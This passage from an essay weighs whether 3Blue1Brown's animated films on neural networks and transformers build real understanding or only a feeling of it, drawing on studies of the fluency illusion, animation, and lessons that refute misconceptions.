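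An oversimplified film can still improve a viewer's understanding, because the alternative is often a worse picture. A student who thinks the model searches its training data may watch the film on MLP blocks and conclude that the model keeps each fact in its own neuron. That is also wrong for most facts, as far as researchers can tell, but the student would now be right that the facts are stored in the model's weights. Nobody has measured how often viewers improve in this way, or how often they start with a vague but harmless idea and end with a specific mistake.

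### Seeing it done twenty times

The best-known evidence that watching makes people overconfident comes from studies of physical skills. *Easier Seen Than Done* (Kardas and O'Brien, 2018) reports six experiments with 2,225 participants in total. In three of them, people watched a short clip, once or 20 times, of someone performing a task well. The researchers then compared how well people expected to do with how well they did.

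| Task | Participants | Expected after 1 viewing | Expected after 20 | Actual after 1 viewing | Actual after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dart, out of 100 points | 193 | 34.2 | 43.6 | 26.8 | 21.2 |
| Moonwalk, rated from 1 to 10 | 100 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Tracing game, score in per cent | 270 | 56.4 | 67.8 | 48.1 | 49.2 |

Repeated viewing raised people's expectations of how well they would do in every task, but their performance did not improve significantly in any of them. In another experiment, 1,003 people rated their confidence that they could pull a tablecloth out from under the dishes. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 3.1 after one viewing and 3.9 after 20. Reading instructions for a minute instead of five seconds made no significant difference to confidence.

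These results are often a poor guide to what happens when someone watches a 26-minute explanation once. The clips lasted a few seconds and explained nothing, and the tasks required coordination that people can't get from watching. After a single viewing, people did not significantly overestimate how well they would throw darts or moonwalk, though they did overestimate themselves at the tracing game. Most of the overestimation came from repeated viewing. A viewer who replays the attention film several times and finds it easier each time may therefore be at more risk of overconfidence, but replaying an explanation can also help someone understand it, whereas replaying a dart throw did not help people throw better.

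The last experiment suggests a remedy. Participants watched someone juggle bowling pins many times, then rated how much they had learned. Among those who then held the pins for a minute without juggling, the average rating fell from 3.1 to 2.2 out of 7. Ratings hardly changed among people who instead wrote an explanation of the technique or read about the pins' size and weight. For attention, the equivalent of holding the pins might be calculating one word's weights by hand from four scores. This takes a couple of minutes and will show people who have only watched the dots change size whether they know what the softmax function does.

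Kardas and O'Brien also suggest that watching someone work through a learning curve might make viewers' expectations more realistic. If so, Nanda's recorded research sessions may be less likely than a polished film to make viewers overconfident.

### Fluent lecturers and harder lessons

Several experiments have varied how fluently a lecturer speaks while keeping the material the same. In a 2013 study by Shana Carpenter and her colleagues, students watched a short science explanation by an instructor who either stood upright and made eye contact or fumbled through notes. Students who saw the fluent version thought they had learned more, but they remembered about as much as those who saw the other version. BPS Research Digest's *Engaging lecturers can breed overconfidence* (2013) points out that the lecture was very brief, and that a fumbling lecturer might do more harm in real life by making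 students daydream or skip class.

Longer lectures gave less consistent results. In *The effect of instructor fluency on students' perceptions of instructors*, Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues (2016) used a 22-minute recording. Students rated the fluent instructor more highly, but they were not more confident overall about what they had learned, and their test scores did not consistently differ from the other group's. *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning* used a 31-minute recording in which the instructor either used gestures, voice and pauses well or read from notes with a hunched posture. The fluent version reproduced the original pattern, raising students' estimates of their learning without improving their memory of the lecture. *Effects of lecture fluency and instructor experience on students' judgments of learning* (2019) sums up the research by saying fluency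 "often inflates" such judgments.

These lectures were about as long as the attention film, and students watched them on video, so they are a closer comparison than the darts example. But the lectures differed only in delivery, while much of the polish in a 3Blue1Brown film is in the explanation itself, such as a grid that shows which words affect which. A good diagram may add a lot to what viewers learn, even if a pleasant voice adds nothing.

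*Researching for better instructional methods using AB experiments in MOOCs* compares two video formats in a free online course, one noticeably more fluent than the other. In one lesson, 93 per cent of students with the more fluent format got the final answer right, compared with 83 per cent of the others, and they spent less time watching. In another lesson, the figures were 74 and 66 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant. The formats differed in more than fluency, so it is hard to know what helped.

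Pictures can also raise confidence when they explain nothing. In *Uninformative photos can increase people's perceived knowledge of complicated processes*, people who saw a photo of, say, a rainbow thought they knew more about how rainbows form. The researchers suspect that the photo makes related thoughts come to mind more easily and that people mistake this ease for knowledge. Sanderson's diagrams contain real information, but a glowing network in the background of a news report may have the same effect as the rainbow photo.

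*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) reports a stronger test of felt against actual learning, in which 149 Harvard physics students were randomly split into two groups. For a class on static equilibrium, one group listened to a polished lecture, while students in the other worked on the same problems in small teams before the instructor explained the solutions. The two groups swapped methods for a class on fluids. Both methods used the same slides, handouts and solutions, and a researcher who had not seen the teaching materials wrote the tests.

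Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after the active class than after the lecture, so the average student in the active class would have outscored about two-thirds of the lecture group. But students rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower after the active class. The researchers think students took the extra effort as a sign that they were learning badly.

The comparison is between two ways of learning, so the lecture may still have taught students something. But the result suggests that someone who feels enlightened after a film might have learned more from a frustrating half-hour of problems. However, students in a physics course have to come to class, while most of 3Blue1Brown's viewers probably wouldn't do a worksheet if Sanderson replaced the film with one.

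Deslauriers put the point more strongly in The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning*. He said students feel they are learning after a superstar's lecture, but "an hour later, they're not going to remember it". His experiment can't confirm that they forget, because students took the tests at the end of each class.

### Animation, and saying what is wrong

Animation seems to help people learn a little more than still pictures do. In 2016, Sandra Berney and Mireille Bétrancourt combined 140 comparisons of the two from 61 studies with about 7,000 participants. On average, animation improved learning by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to put the average learner ahead of about 59 per cent of those who saw still pictures. The benefit rose to 0.34 when the animation had spoken commentary, as in Sanderson's films.

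This small average is consistent with the quiz, in which 3Blue1Brown's viewers did no better than people who read a blog post. An experiment would need about 300 people per group to detect a difference of 0.23 reliably, and Cho and colleagues had 30. The blog post and the films also differed in wording, order and examples. The studies that Berney and Bétrancourt combined cover many subjects, so their average is weak evidence about whether animation helps with vectors of 12,288 numbers, which nobody can draw accurately.

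Whether a video addresses misconceptions may matter more than whether it is animated. For his doctorate in physics education, Derek Muller, later known for the YouTube channel Veritasium, tested the effect of addressing misconceptions. He and his colleagues assigned 364 first-year physics students to one of four online lessons on Newton's first two laws of motion. The first was a concise lecture, and the second was the same lecture with interesting extra material. In the third, the lecturer also stated and refuted common misconceptions, and in the fourth, a student and a tutor discussed the same misconceptions.

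The two lessons that dealt with misconceptions produced gains about 0.8 standard deviations larger than the concise lecture. Students who knew least benefited most, and the more knowledgeable ones were not held back. In a video about this research, Muller says students called the plain explanations clear and easy to understand, and the more effective ones confusing. *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) cites similar evidence from research on school mathematics that teaching aimed directly at misconceptions works better than repeating the correct procedure.

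This method suits Newton's laws especially well because nearly everyone starts with wrong ideas about force and motion. Few people have any intuition about residual streams, but the student surveys suggest that many think a language model looks up its answers. An explainer could mention that idea and reject it in half a minute.

A film-maker can also refute a misconception that the film is about to create. Muller presented each misconception together with its refutation, which suggests that Sanderson should give his caveat about the Michael Jordan example while the neuron is still on screen. He could show the clean neuron next to a real one that responds to several unrelated things, and ask viewers which they would expect to find in a trained model.

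### Edges and loops

In *But what is a neural network?*, the first film of the 2017 series, Sanderson introduces a network that reads handwritten digits. It takes in the brightness of 784 pixels, passes these numbers through two hidden layers of 16 neurons each, and gives each of the ten digits a score. He points out that a 9 has a loop at the top and a line on the right, and that a loop consists of several short edges. He says he hopes the first hidden layer detects edges and the second combines them into loops and lines, and promises to come back to whether the trained network does this.

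He comes back to it in the second film, *Gradient descent, how neural networks learn*. Each neuron in the first hidden layer has one weight for every pixel, so its weights can form a picture. An edge detector's picture would show a bright streak with dark pixels beside it. The trained network's pictures look almost random, with only loose patterns in the middle. The network still classifies about 96 per cent of new digits correctly. When Sanderson gives it random noise, it classifies the noise as a digit with high confidence.

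Training adjusts about 13,000 weights and biases to improve the ten scores, and nothing rewards the network for detecting edges and loops along the way. Training can therefore produce a less readable arrangement if its scores are good enough. Researchers did find curve detectors feeding into circle detectors in another network, InceptionV1. A viewer who saw only the first film might therefore believe something that is true of some image networks but false of the one on screen.

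The first film, which makes the suggestion, had 22.5 million views in May 2026. The second, which gives the result, has had fewer than half as many. Rewatching alone could explain the gap only if people watched the first film more than twice as often as the second. It is much more likely that many viewers never watched the second.

The gap doesn't measure how many people believe in the edges and loops, which would require asking viewers. A teacher who shows the second film to a hundred students adds only one view. Some people leave the first film before the suggestion, others remember that Sanderson called it a hope, and others learn the truth from a course or a book. Some viewers of the second film will also have stopped before the weights appear, well past the halfway point.

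Sanderson handled caveats better in 2024, when he put them in the same films as the invented examples, although the correction to his demonstration with 10,000 vectors is in the written lesson. Promising to return to a question in the next episode works for a class that has to watch the whole series, but many people on YouTube watch one film because it was recommended to them and may never see the next.

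### Whether a clean picture is a good first step

Issa Rice is one of the more careful critics of 3Blue1Brown. In *3Blue1Brown*, a page on a personal wiki last updated in March 2021, Rice says the channel's films contain "real math" and that their pictures are helpful as well as pretty. But Rice thinks the films create an "illusion of understanding/competence" because they don't stress enough how much work it takes to learn mathematics. Rice guesses, without offering data, that 99.9 per cent of people watch a video and then forget about it, but accepts that the films can be a great supplement to a textbook and tutor for motivated students. The page predates the channel's transformer films.

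Sanderson told the researchers Andy Matuschak and Michael Nielsen that he doubts "more than a small fraction of viewers" take away much detailed understanding of mathematics, according to their essay on tools for thinking, which Rice quotes. Matuschak and Nielsen think the films' extraordinary value is in the emotional connection they create. Rice agrees, but worries that the viewers don't know this.

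Matuschak and Nielsen write that an emotional connection without detailed understanding "has no enduring power". They similarly complain that someone can read analogies in popular books on quantum mechanics for years and feel they understand, but can't apply the reasoning to a new case without caveats they are in no position to understand. The fluffy creature example has the same weakness, because it helps a viewer follow the arithmetic of attention but doesn't show that a head might attend to the first word simply to do nothing.

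On his channel's website, Sanderson says that his goal is "to make more people love math", and that such love "begins with deep understanding". This is hard to reconcile with his reported view of his audience, unless he is content for most people to enjoy the films and a few to understand them well. Even if only 1 per cent of the overview's views led to real understanding, that would be 110,000 views.

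Sanderson has also defended starting with a simplified case. In the first film of 2017, he explains that he will use the plainest kind of network because people need to understand it before they can understand the more powerful modern variants. Beckmann similarly defends the Michael Jordan example as an idealised case. Both arguments are reasonable, but they depend on viewers continuing to the harder material, or at least knowing that it exists.

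A user of Cho and colleagues' tool felt able to map out the process, as "a children's drawing of the solar system in crayon", and understood that everything moves around everything else. Someone who mistakes such a rough picture for a detailed one has less reason to look further than someone who knows it is rough and can add to it later.

There is some evidence that easy explanations make people less cautious. In 2017, Lisa Scharrer and her colleagues had members of the public read real science articles, some written for a general audience and others for experts. After reading the popular articles, they agreed more with the claims and were more confident in their own judgement of them. The researchers worry that readers of popular articles underestimate how much they depend on experts. The experiment compared easy texts with difficult ones written for experts, and did not test videos. If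 the effect carries over, someone who has enjoyed a clear animation of a transformer may feel more qualified than they are to judge a headline about reading Claude's thoughts.

The critics are right that feeling you understand something is poor evidence that you have learned it, but they haven't shown that the transformer videos mislead people more than other introductions do. Beginners do need a simple model, as the defenders say, but the quiz results give little reason to think a video is enough on its own.

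The two sides largely agree on what a viewer should do next. In the second film of 2017, Sanderson tells viewers that the ideas will stick only if they engage actively with them. He asks them to pause and think about how they would change the network to make it better at picking up edges. He then recommends a free online book, with code and data to experiment with, by Michael Nielsen, who co-wrote the essay that Rice quotes. Some of Nanda's viewers paused in the same way to predict his next result, but viewers can keep watching a film without doing the exercise.

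Several people in the film group of Cho and colleagues' experiment asked for short quizzes or activities during the film. YouTube now lets some creators add quizzes, and says viewers answered an average of 3.5 million a month in early 2025. It names Veritasium among the channels that use them. The company says quizzes turn passive watching into active learning, but the number of answers doesn't show whether anyone learned more. After the fluffy creature example, a quiz could ask whether researchers had found that head in a real model. Viewers who answered yes would learn that Sanderson had made it up, and the totals would give the first real measure of how many people hadn't realized this.
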